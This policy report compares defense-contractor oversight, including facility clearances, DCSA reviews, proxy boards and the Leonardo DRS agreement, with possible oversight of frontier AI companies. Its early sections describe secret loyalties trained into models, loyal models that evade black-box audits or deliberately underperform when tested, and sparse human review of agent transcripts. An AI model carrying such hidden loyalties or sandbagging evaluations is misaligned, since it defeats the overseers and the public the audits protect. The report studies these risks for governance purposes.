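# Security Clearances, Proxy Boards and Resident Inspectors as Models for Oversight inside AI Companies

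## Why a democracy would place overseers inside a private company

Embedded oversight places people or duties permanently inside a firm, while most regulation relies on occasional checks from outside. Democracies tend to reserve it for private firms whose failure or disloyalty could endanger the state. The United States applies it to defense contractors that handle secrets, contractors with foreign owners, nuclear power plants and large banks. Britain has applied it to the software of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

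Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are now candidates for similar treatment. The Pentagon historically built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production, as the think tank CEPA points out, but private firms with shareholders around the world now develop frontier AI. A few of these firms may eventually have systems that could help a small group take over a country. In this report, an insider power grab is an attempt by a company's leaders or staff to use its AI to take political power unlawfully.

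No one is publicly known to have tried to seize power from inside an AI company. The case for guarding against it rests on arguments about what AI could soon do and a few laboratory demonstrations, and a reader may reasonably doubt that anyone would want to try. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company takes power. The group openly assumes that the executive is power-hungry and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. But oversight doesn't require believing that most executives are like this, just as governments vet missile engineers without thinking that most of them are spies.

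### What happens inside an AI company

The core of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A training run is the long computation, usually on thousands of specialized chips, that produces or adjusts the weights. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models for its own work, often before public release.

The version of a model that a company uses internally can differ considerably from the one it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and are often used by companies for research. Staff may also give an internal model permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

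AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, already do much of the work inside these companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code that enters the company's codebase. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. Humans still set the broad direction of research and approve major steps such as releasing a model.

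Pistillo and colleagues collected these figures to warn about AI escaping human control, but they also matter for the separate danger of a disloyal executive. An executive who wanted to tamper with a model once needed the help, or at least the inattention, of many engineers. With agents doing the work and other agents checking it, far fewer people would be able to notice.

Outsiders would know even less about a model used only inside a company, because it isn't examined by the customers, researchers, journalists and competitors who examine a model that is sold. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, call for quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither provides for independent verification. A proposed federal law would let officials request code, data and weights, but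 it includes no way to enforce this for a system that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civilian plants, work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

More detailed reporting would narrow the gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who governs them. Such reports could help a lot against carelessness but much less against a power grab, because the executives who approve a report may be the people it would incriminate.

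### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

The argument that AI could make such a power grab possible comes mainly from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse.

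In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how coups succeed. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. A minority of the army can take power this way if the majority is unsure what everyone else thinks. Society can still refuse to cooperate afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because discontent was so widespread. Sufficiently capable AI could replace both the soldiers and the civilians who refuse to cooperate.

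One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This loyalty can be open. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but lawful orders, possibly including orders that prepare a coup. In a similar scenario, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

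Secret loyalties are the factor most specific to AI companies. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI model, to serve one person or group. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that the loyalty must be instilled on purpose. Forethought expects models to pass it on to their successors. In this scenario, a chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, those models do the same to their successors, and eventually an army buys a descendant that passes every security test. Davidson told Filan that secret loyalties in 10% of military systems would be enough if the other 90% stood idle in a constitutional crisis.

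In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very hard to train a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because doing so would take so much skilled human labor. Newer evidence weakens that judgment somewhat. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that these loyalties evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor can question the model but cannot examine its internals. These are proofs of concept, far from a loyalty that survives several generations of models. Still, the result bears directly on where to place an overseer, because testing from the outside failed.

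The last item on the list is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Forethought is concerned with weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs and accelerating research may leave only one or a few leading developers. Inside each one, managers may restrict the strongest models on security grounds while a chief executive demands unmonitored use for the sake of productivity. The chief executive could also conceal how good the models are, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when outsiders test it.

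These factors reinforce one another, because openly loyal AI workers are well suited to inserting secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best research models makes the insertion harder for anyone else to detect. The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely on AI. In 2025 Forethought noted broad disagreement about whether and when such AI would arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Anthropic's figures indicate that the automation of AI research, on which the inheritance story depends, has advanced quickly since then.

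### What Forethought asks of governments

Forethought wants governments to use procurement terms, regulation and legislation to require safeguards from AI developers. It also wants both the executive and the legislature to build enough technical skill to check on the developers. Developers would share information about their models' capabilities, the rules the models follow, and who uses how much computing power for what. Where publishing this information would be dangerous, it should still reach a good number of employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors.

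The auditors would need unusually deep access to the inside of the model, the training data, and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. Whistleblower protection would be a failsafe. Regulation could also require approval before some dangerous projects begin. Forethought advises against merging frontier development into one national project unless other risks require it, because no equally capable outsider would be left to check that project's models.

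A leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove these safeguards first. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk for many of them, but argues that some cannot be cancelled by a company or a government acting alone, and that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy opportunity. The second argument seems stronger for embedded oversight, which could make a coup less easy without having to be impossible to defeat.

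Forethought leaves open whether any official should be stationed inside the company. But it lists heads of state and military officials, as well as company executives, among the people to worry about. An inspector who answers only to the president might stop a chief executive's plot and give the president the means to carry out another.

### Huntington's two kinds of control

Democracies have faced this difficulty before with armies. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the basic problem as reconciling a military strong enough to do what civilians ask with one subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. The best-known answer is in the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which distinguishes objective from subjective civilian control.

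Owens (2007), in *Democracy at Arms*, summarizes objective control as a bargain. Civilians decide policy and grand strategy and leave operations and tactics to a professional officer corps. In exchange, the officers stay out of politics and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state." Huntington believed this made the military safer for democracy and better at fighting.

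Subjective control gives up that separation. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2022) describes it as making the military in the image of society. In practice, "society" always means a particular civilian group, such as a party or a branch of government, and Huntington objected that subjective control increases that group's power over the armed forces. The American founders had a similar fear. According to *Mightier Than the Sword*, they regarded the army as an instrument and worried mainly about the civilians who commanded it, especially any who might win its personal loyalty.

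For an AI company, objective control would mean that the firm runs its own research and business, serves no faction, and deals on the same lawful terms with whoever wins the next election. Overseers would check a limited set of matters set by law and report to more than one branch of government. Subjective control would be dangerous because it might make the company very obedient to the people in office, who would choose friendly overseers or directors, steer contracts toward cooperative executives, and press for models that favor their side.

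Politicization is the use of oversight powers to reward, punish or steer a firm for the benefit of those in office. An official can do this without breaking the law, by applying a valid rule to a disfavored company and overlooking the same fault in a friendly one.

A standard objection to Huntington is that military and political matters do not separate so neatly. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, points to the 2009 review of American strategy in Afghanistan, in which General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. McChrystal later said he had acted as a "technician" with operational needs, but the request had large political consequences. Brooks writes that military leaders seemed to play down the political limits on what the strategy could achieve. She also argues that politicians who embrace Huntington's model can oversee the armed forces too little. Owens cites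 Eliot Cohen's work on Lincoln and Churchill, who routinely intervened in operations and even tactics.

The objection applies at least as strongly to AI companies. Whether a model should refuse to help a government with surveillance is both an engineering decision and a political one. Companies also lack the officer corps's long tradition of neutrality, and the chief executive who would enjoy the autonomy may be the person under suspicion. So a democracy could not simply grant AI companies independence and trust their professionalism. Huntington's distinction is still useful for the narrower purpose of asking whether an oversight arrangement would work the same way after a change of government.

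### Four questions for every case

The existing arrangements differ in their details, and four questions make them comparable.

- What legal hook lets the overseer in? Usually the firm wants something from the state, such as a contract, a license or permission for a foreign purchase, and accepts oversight as the price. A firm that can do without the contract may be able to do without the overseer.
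- Who sits inside, and who pays them? The person may be a government employee, a private citizen whom the government has approved, or a member of the firm's own staff with legal duties to the state. Whoever controls the salary and can dismiss the overseer has some influence over what the overseer chooses to notice.
- What may they see? Access can stop at documents that managers select, or it can extend to premises, meetings and working systems. At an AI company the equivalent would run from written summaries to the weights, the training code and the logs of internal use.
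- What can they do about it? Some overseers can only report, in which case it matters a great deal who receives the report. Others can halt work or start a process that costs the firm its license. Stronger powers make a warning harder to ignore, and they are also more tempting to a government that wants to punish a company for its politics.

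## Facility security clearances for defense contractors

An American company needs a facility security clearance before it may handle classified information. The clearance is the government's finding that the company is fit to do so, and despite its name it covers the business as well as the buildings. It is part of the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order created in 1993 to replace agencies' separate programs. The program's rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The basic policy is that a contractor should protect classified information as well as the executive branch would.

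The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does most of the checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined DCSA's work in April 2026. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA acts for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90% to 95% of the government's classified contracts.

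Each company appoints and pays its own employees to fill security posts. DCSA doesn't station anyone inside the company, but it visits periodically to check whether those employees are doing the job.

### How a company gets a clearance

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a clearance, because the company can't apply for one itself. Sponsorship can happen as early as the bidding stage. The company must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, and DCSA can end the clearance if that need ends. The program therefore has no power over a company that doesn't want classified work.

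The sponsored company then fills in Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about foreign ownership, debts and other ties. The form is a burden for a large business. One question covers any agreements with foreign persons. In March 2026 an industry representative, Jane Dinkel, complained that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals. Her complaint appears in the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026), the record of a committee where government and contractors discuss the program. If a foreign interest has too much influence, DCSA can refuse the clearance or require protections such as a proxy board. The company also signs a security agreement with the Defense Department that binds it to the program's rules.

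DCSA considers the company's record of integrity and lawful conduct, and whether the company poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The senior manager and the two main security officers must be US citizens, with rare exceptions, and must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's.

The rules are looser for other powerful people. Majority owners, directors and anyone else able to influence the company's management go on a list, and DCSA decides whether each needs a clearance. If someone does not, the company's board passes a resolution to exclude that person, affirming that they will have no access to classified information and do not hold a position from which they could harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A major shareholder can therefore keep considerable power over the rest of the business without a background investigation, partly because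 of assurances from a board that the shareholder may have helped choose.

To see classified information, ordinary employees need a personal clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. Companies must keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

### The company's own security officers

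The Code of Federal Regulations requires each cleared company to fill three posts from its own staff.

- The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility and can't delegate that accountability. This person appoints the other two officers and must stay fully informed about the classified work. Once a year the official certifies to DCSA in writing that the company has inspected itself, fixed what it found and briefed its other key managers.
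- The facility security officer runs security from day to day. Cleared employees bring reportable information to this officer, who in practice is DCSA's main contact at the company.
- The insider threat program senior official runs a program to gather and combine signs that an employee may misuse authorized access, and to report them. The signs may come from personnel files, security records or computer monitoring.

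One employee may hold more than one post, as often happens in small companies. A company that processes classified information on its own computers also appoints a manager for the security of those systems.

Most of the reporting duties fall on the company as a whole. It must write promptly to the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities at any of its locations, and send DCSA a copy. It reports nearly everything else to DCSA, including changes of ownership or key managers, suspicious approaches to staff, and any loss or suspected compromise of classified information. After a suspected loss, the company conducts a preliminary inquiry, reports what it has confirmed, and later sends a final report that names whoever was responsible and describes any discipline.

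The company must also report "adverse information" about cleared employees, which is anything that reflects badly on their integrity or suggests that they may not be able to protect secrets. It must do so even if it has already fired the person. Managers may not report rumor or innuendo, but courts have held that an employee can't win a defamation suit over a required report. Contractors and subcontractors must report serious security problems at each other's businesses.

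These arrangements are suited to catching careless or disloyal employees lower in the company, but much less suited to catching the person at the top, who appoints both of the officers responsible for detecting problems. Employees can bypass their managers by calling a government hotline, and companies must tell them about it, though the rules encourage employees to try company channels first.

### How much DCSA checks

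DCSA decides how often to review each company, and Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of 12 or 18 months. The agency usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and it now conducts some reviews remotely. Its staff can interview employees in private, read personnel and security records, and search any area under the company's control. They then rate how well the company protects classified information, and the rating affects how long the company has to correct any faults.

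These powers are strong on paper, but DCSA has few people to use them. GAO counted more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems in industry. In fiscal year 2025 DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security, 329 of them in the field, or about one field employee for every 38 facilities. The agency completed 4,634 reviews that year, roughly one for every three facilities. It had completed 4,692 the year before and 49 in 2021, when the pandemic stopped most visits.

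GAO found that DCSA conducts less than 40% of the security reviews it is supposed to. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. In 2023 DCSA asked the Pentagon for more staff, and its preferred option would have added 436 field positions. By September 2025 the Pentagon had not adopted any of the options, and officials there said the request lacked supporting data. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO a plan that includes reassigning some staff and changing the review schedule, which could close part of the gap simply by requiring fewer reviews.

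The agency has also tried to save effort by assigning about 5,000 lower-risk facilities, which keep no classified material on site, to a central office. In June 2025 that office had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors. All 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff criticized the office.

DCSA had 815 security violations open at some point in fiscal year 2025, and had closed about 70% of them by September. Companies reported most of the violations, and most were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. This is decent evidence that self-reporting works for accidents, which a company has little reason to hide and which can look worse if someone else finds them, but weak evidence about whether it works for deliberate wrongdoing by managers.

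DCSA's own reviewers had identified a further 1,032 weaknesses that were still open in September 2025. The largest groups concerned procedures (231) and security training (204). Another 137 were reporting weaknesses, which can include failing to pass on adverse information about employees. Most of the 1,032 were ordinary compliance lapses, and 78% had been open for 90 days or less.

### From corrective action to revocation

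When DCSA finds a problem, it usually gives the company a deadline to fix it and then follows up. The company must also keep a graduated scale of discipline for individual employees and report the discipline it imposes to DCSA. If DCSA suspends or revokes an employee's clearance, the company must cut off that person's access immediately.

DCSA can go further and invalidate the company's clearance. The company then can't bid for or receive new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information or follow the rules. After revocation, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

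Losing its facility clearance could put a company that depends on defense contracts out of business, though one with large commercial sales might survive. The government may also hesitate to revoke the clearance of a company whose product it badly needs. When it invalidates a clearance, it can avoid disruption by letting the company continue existing work.

The government can also put pressure on a contractor through its senior manager's clearance. The company can keep its own clearance only if that manager stays eligible, so a decision about one person can force a private business to change its leadership. This power could help remove a disloyal chief executive, but officials could also abuse it for political ends.

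### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance. He had worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first for Dell and then for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) put the number of documents he stole at 1.5 million.

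The committee portrayed Snowden as a disgruntled employee who often fought with managers and was reprimanded two weeks before he started downloading files illegally. Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions (The Intercept, *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods*, 2016). But even if the committee's account is accurate, it's doubtful that anyone had to report much in advance. A quarrel at work doesn't usually suggest that a person can't be trusted with secrets, and a system that treated every reprimand as a warning of espionage would produce more reports than investigators could handle.

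Snowden's copying was clearly reportable, but nobody in a position to report it noticed in time. The companies that employed him were badly placed to notice because the computers and the building belonged to the NSA. Under the current rules, too, a contractor's staff at a government site follow the host's security procedures. Their employer must report what it learns about them but may see little of their daily work.

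The main change for contractors was the insider threat program, which the Defense Department began requiring cleared companies to run in 2016. The government had begun building such programs for its own agencies before Snowden's disclosures. Whether they would stop another Snowden is uncertain. More than three years after the disclosures began, the House Intelligence Committee still thought the NSA and the other intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent a repeat.

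### Aaron Alexis

The failure in the second case is easier to trace, because the company did know. On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis used a valid access card to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he was due to update classified computers. He was carrying a hidden shotgun, and he killed 12 people and wounded four before police shot him dead.

Alexis held a Secret clearance and worked for The Experts, an information technology subcontractor to HP Enterprise Services. Some weeks earlier, while working at a Navy site in Rhode Island, he had said that he was hearing voices, that three people were following him, and that an "ultrasonic device" was pinning him to his bed. Police who came to his hotel learned that he had taken the bed apart to look for someone underneath and had taped a microphone to the ceiling. Executives at The Experts met to discuss him, according to the Los Angeles Times'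 *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014).

The company's leaders decided not to tell the government about Alexis. Navy investigators concluded that the leaders were concerned he might harm others and that the program's manual required them to report. HP Enterprise Services also knew of worrying behavior and failed to report it. The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) treats these two failures as the most important. If officials had received a report, assessed it properly and acted on it, Alexis would have lost his access.

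That is a lot to assume, given how the government had handled earlier warnings. Navy officials had granted Alexis a clearance without resolving gaps in his background investigation, and his old reserve squadron had not passed on adverse information. The Navy offices in charge of the contract had not effectively overseen the companies' personnel security. Investigators also had trouble getting police records. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) identified 450 police departments that did not cooperate with federal background checks, including the one in Seattle, where Alexis had a gun-related arrest.

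Still, the companies' failure to report is the more worrying part for anyone considering relying on self-policing. The executives of The Experts had a legal duty to report and nothing to gain from a shooting. They were concerned enough about a troubled employee to call a meeting, but they made no report. It seems optimistic to expect better from executives who would have to report themselves or a close ally.

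The Navy investigators recommended auditing whether contractors were meeting their personnel security duties and checking that contracts contained the right security clauses. An internal Pentagon review also found that stricter vetting could have prevented the attack (Nicks, 2014, *Navy Yard Shooting*).

### Continuous vetting

Both cases exposed a weakness in how the government checked people who already had clearances. It reinvestigated them only once every several years, and in between it relied on employers, colleagues and the employees themselves to report problems. Continuous vetting replaces the repeat investigations with automated checks of records such as criminal and financial databases. Officials look into the alerts that worrying records trigger.

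In 2022 guidance that HSToday published, DCSA told contractors to expect no more periodic reinvestigations. DCSA (2026) confirmed this in a May notice and asked every cleared contractor employee to submit an updated questionnaire every five years. At the end of June, it stopped offering almost all of the old reinvestigations.

About 948,000 contractor employees are now enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone in the system (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The number of alerts is a problem. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in a single quarter, and 92% were low-risk. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs, and they want their own security officers to help resolve the alerts.

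The Performance Accountability Council leads the government's vetting reforms. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, citing delay in improving continuous vetting.

Continuous vetting is probably an improvement for problems that leave an official record, such as an arrest or a large debt, but it would have helped less with the warning signs in these two cases. Supervisors and the police who came to Alexis's hotel knew about his delusions, which might never have entered a database that the system checks. Snowden's copying would have shown up in the NSA's computer logs, if anywhere. Neither case gives much reason to think that better record checks can replace a colleague or manager who is willing to speak up.

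### What the program does not examine

The program exists to protect classified information. DCSA reviewers don't ask whether a company's commercial products are safe, or what its leaders plan to do with them. The program's own requirements don't cover even sensitive government information if it is unclassified, though reviewers may sometimes check it during the same visit.

The focus is narrow even when hackers break into a cleared defense contractor's network. The Defense Department can ask for access to the company's equipment and data to investigate, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to give that access only to determine whether the hackers took information created by or for the department and, if so, what they took.

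Facility clearances would not address most of the danger at an AI company. Suppose a chief executive ordered engineers to train a secret loyalty into a model built from public and commercial data. The model weights wouldn't be classified. If the company then ran the model on a classified network, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would check the security of that network and the clearances of the people using it. Despite the model's secret loyalty, the company could receive an excellent rating because it stored every document properly and every employee had completed the training.

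The background check on the chief executive would be of some use. It covers allegiance to the United States as well as finances and foreign ties, so a person with a known history of plotting against the government should fail. But an ambitious executive with no such history would probably pass, and the check would not detect instructions the executive later gave an AI system.

A cleared contractor must report "subversive activities" to the FBI whether or not classified information is involved, and a plan to seize power with the company's AI would arguably count. An honest security officer who learned of such a plan could cite this duty when reporting the plan to the FBI. But the officer would first have to find out about it, and the program doesn't make security officers responsible for examining how the company trains its commercial models.

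## Proxy boards and outside directors at foreign-owned contractors

The clearance program relies on a company's leaders to police everyone below them, which makes little sense if a foreign company or government can choose those leaders. But the United States also wants foreign investment in its defense industry, so it changes who controls foreign-owned companies instead of turning them away. Under the strictest arrangements, the foreign owner keeps the profits but hands its votes to American citizens whom the government has approved.

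### When a company counts as under foreign influence

Under the government-wide rule in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a cleared company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has power over its management or operations that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. The power can be indirect, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

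DCSA considers the size of the foreign stake alongside other factors, such as whether a foreign government owns part of the investor, how sensitive the information is, and whether there is any record of spying on American targets. A company with only American owners can also be under FOCI, for instance because it owes a large debt to a foreign bank or earns much of its income abroad. It may be able to resolve this by paying off the loan or finding other customers. Foreign ownership usually calls for a formal commitment by the board, and often for new directors.

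DCSA opens a review if a company answers "yes" to any of the nine questions on the February 2026 version of Standard Form 328, as Jones explains in *FOCI and the SF-328*.

A company must resolve any FOCI before it can get its first clearance. A company that already has a clearance must notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and propose a remedy. Under the contractor rules in eCFR, it may keep its clearance while it negotiates that remedy with DCSA, provided that it does so in good faith and nothing suggests that classified information is at risk.

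### From a board resolution to a voting trust

DCSA has five standard remedies for foreign ownership, and the choice depends mainly on how much control the investor has.

A board resolution can be enough when the foreign investor has no right to appoint a director. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national with 10% of the voting stock. The existing directors identify the investor, certify that they can keep the investor away from classified information, and promise not to offer the investor a position that could influence classified work. They certify every year that the resolution is still effective. The board's membership doesn't change, and the investor keeps all voting rights.

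A security control agreement applies when a foreign investor can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, as with a Danish corporation that owns 25%. The investor's representative, called an inside director, may take part in business decisions but may not see classified information. The board must also include at least one outside director, a US citizen who has no ties to the company or the investor and whom the government has cleared and approved.

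A special security agreement is used when a foreign interest effectively owns or controls a company. The owner keeps its shareholder votes and a direct voice in running the business, but it can't have a majority on the board. The board usually has three outside directors, one or two cleared American managers, and one or two inside directors.

The company also loses automatic access to "proscribed" information, which includes Top Secret material and secrets about intelligence, secure communications and nuclear weapons. Before the company can get access, DCSA must determine that it would be consistent with national security. For some categories another agency must also agree, such as the NSA for secure communications, and that agency has 30 days to answer.

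Under a proxy agreement, the company can work with proscribed information without this extra step, but the owner gives up its voting rights to proxy holders, usually three, who are government-approved US citizens. They sit on the board and elect the other directors. The owner must still approve a few fundamental decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of the company. The company must also be able to survive without the owner's support.

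A voting trust is almost the same as a proxy board, except that the owner also transfers legal title to trustees. The practical difference looks small, because the owner gives up its votes either way.

A foreign buyer of a defense company therefore has to choose between keeping a say in the business under a special security agreement, at the risk of losing some of the most secret work, and giving up control so that the company can compete for everything. If a company can't or won't accept any remedy, an agency with a compelling need can still ask DCSA for a limited clearance that covers only that agency's information, but the agency must accept the risk.

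### Leonardo DRS

Leonardo DRS, a defense company in Arlington, Virginia, has about 7,300 employees and makes products including sensors, lasers and electronic warfare equipment. The Italian defense company Leonardo owns 71.3% of it, and the remaining shares trade on Nasdaq. The Italian government owns about 30% of Leonardo.

Leonardo DRS operates under a proxy agreement (*Proxy Statement*, 2026), and the full text is in its *Form 8-K* (2025). The current version took effect in March 2025 and has a five-year term. The company had worked under an interim version since 2021 while it waited for the Pentagon to approve a final one.

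The agreement requires at least five proxy holders instead of the usual three, and they hold five of the nine board seats. They choose the other four directors, including the chief executive, from candidates the owner proposes. They then cast the owner's 71.3% of the votes for all nine, which is enough to elect them.

Leonardo has kept many powers over the company. The proxy holders need its written approval to merge or dissolve the company, file for bankruptcy, borrow beyond a set limit, or sell defense patents outside the normal course of business. They also need it for most purchases or sales of businesses and assets worth more than 2% of the previous year's revenue. Any vote that breaches these rights is void. A separate agreement from June 2025 gives Leonardo's American holding company a veto over new classes of stock, stock exchange listings and a change of auditor. Leonardo also receives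 dividends on its shares and can ask for monthly financial results.

Leonardo can no longer tell the company what to do. The proxy holders may not take direction from it on any matter before the board, and they must immediately report to DCSA any attempt at forbidden influence. The two businesses also trade very little with each other. In 2025 Leonardo DRS sold $29 million of goods and services to the rest of the Leonardo group and bought $7 million from it, compared with the $4.2 billion in orders it took that year.

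### The security committee, the plans and the visitor log

All the remedies except a board resolution require a permanent committee to oversee security, usually called the Government Security Committee. At Leonardo DRS it consists of the five proxy holders, the chief executive, the general counsel, the facility security officer and a technology control officer. It met four times in 2025.

A proxy holder chairs the committee, and the company needs the chair's consent to appoint or remove its security officer. A security officer at Leonardo DRS who reports something awkward about management is therefore better protected than one whose job depends on the senior manager alone.

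The committee oversees several written plans. The technology control plan protects export-controlled information, which the company may not send abroad without government authorization even if it isn't classified. The electronic communications plan covers email, telephone and video calls, and computer networks, and it includes a diagram of the networks the company shares with its owner. This plan has to prevent improper influence as well as leaks, since an owner could steer classified work by email without seeing any classified information. Another plan lists the services, staff and business deals that the company and its owner share. DCSA must approve shared employees in advance, but the committee can approve ordinary contracts itself. The two companies also need DCSA's permission to house their staff in the same premises.

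Before employees of Leonardo DRS and its parent can meet, they must send the security officer a written request that explains the exact purpose, and a designated proxy holder must approve it. This applies to meetings anywhere in the world, and the committee can extend it to video and telephone calls. Visits that last more than 30 consecutive business days, or add up to more than 200 days in a year, also need DCSA's approval. Friends from the two companies may have dinner without permission, but they must file a written report afterwards.

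The company keeps a record of who met, where, and what they discussed. The proxy holders review new entries at each committee meeting, and DCSA can inspect them. The record depends on staff reporting their meetings, so two people who wanted to hide a conversation could leave it out. But they would be breaking a clear rule, and anyone who learned of the unrecorded meeting would know something was wrong.

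Each year, the chief executive and the committee's chair send DCSA a joint report. They must describe every breach of the agreement, deliberate or not, and what the company has done to prevent another. They must also explain changes in management, confirm that the visit records are in order, and list any transfers of classified or export-controlled information to the parent. The report names the company's foreign creditors and its main foreign sources of income. DCSA also holds an annual meeting with the proxy holders, senior managers and the owner's representatives to discuss whether the agreement is working.

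If Leonardo DRS seriously breaches the agreement, the Pentagon can move its classified contracts to another company at Leonardo DRS's expense, cancel them, revoke its clearance, or bar it from all federal contracts. The Pentagon can also impose safeguards that aren't in the agreement, and it makes the final decision on what the agreement means.

These arrangements assume that the danger comes from the foreign owner, not from the chief executive, who sits on the security committee and signs the annual report.

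### The outside director's two duties

The government leaves it to the companies and their owners to find candidates for these boards. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, kept no list of candidates and suggested that companies try trade associations or the local chamber of commerce, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI*. It reviewed each nominee's résumé and answers to a questionnaire before deciding whether to approve the nomination. Neither nominees nor their immediate families could have had an earlier contractual, financial or employment relationship with the company, its owner or their affiliates. Under the current rules, DCSA also considers whether a nominee sits on too many other boards.

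At Leonardo DRS, this process has produced five proxy holders who have all held senior public posts. Frances Townsend, who chairs the board, was President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, and General George Casey, who chairs the security committee, was the Army's chief of staff. Kenneth Krieg, who once ran acquisition at the Pentagon, also serves on other boards that exist to limit foreign influence. Such people know the security rules and have reputations to lose. They may also be reluctant to embarrass a department where they once worked, though that reluctance matters less when the threat is foreign.

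The company pays the proxy holders, and the owner approves the terms. To stop the owner from using pay as a threat, the agreement forbids pay cuts during a proxy holder's tenure but allows increases in line with normal practice at American public companies. Four of the five proxy holders also held shares in the company in March 2026, which gives them an interest in the company's success. That is not quite the same as the owner's success.

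These directors owe the company the same duties as any other director, but must also keep the foreign owner away from classified work. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* asks them to act in the company's best interests, but consistently with American national security. ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide for contractors, identifies the security duty as the source of friction with the rest of the board.

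Suppose engineers in Italy could cheaply fix a production problem at Leonardo DRS, but only by studying designs the company was not authorized to share. Their help would benefit shareholders, and a director who thought only about profit would look for a way to accept it.

The Leonardo DRS agreement settles such conflicts by ranking the duties. Proxy holders must act in the US national interest, and they serve the company and its shareholders where doing so is "not inconsistent" with that interest. Delaware corporate law governs their duties except where it would conflict with the government's rights under the agreement. So a proxy holder who turned the Italian engineers away would have a good defense if a shareholder objected. The company and its owner must also protect proxy holders against legal claims over how they do the job.

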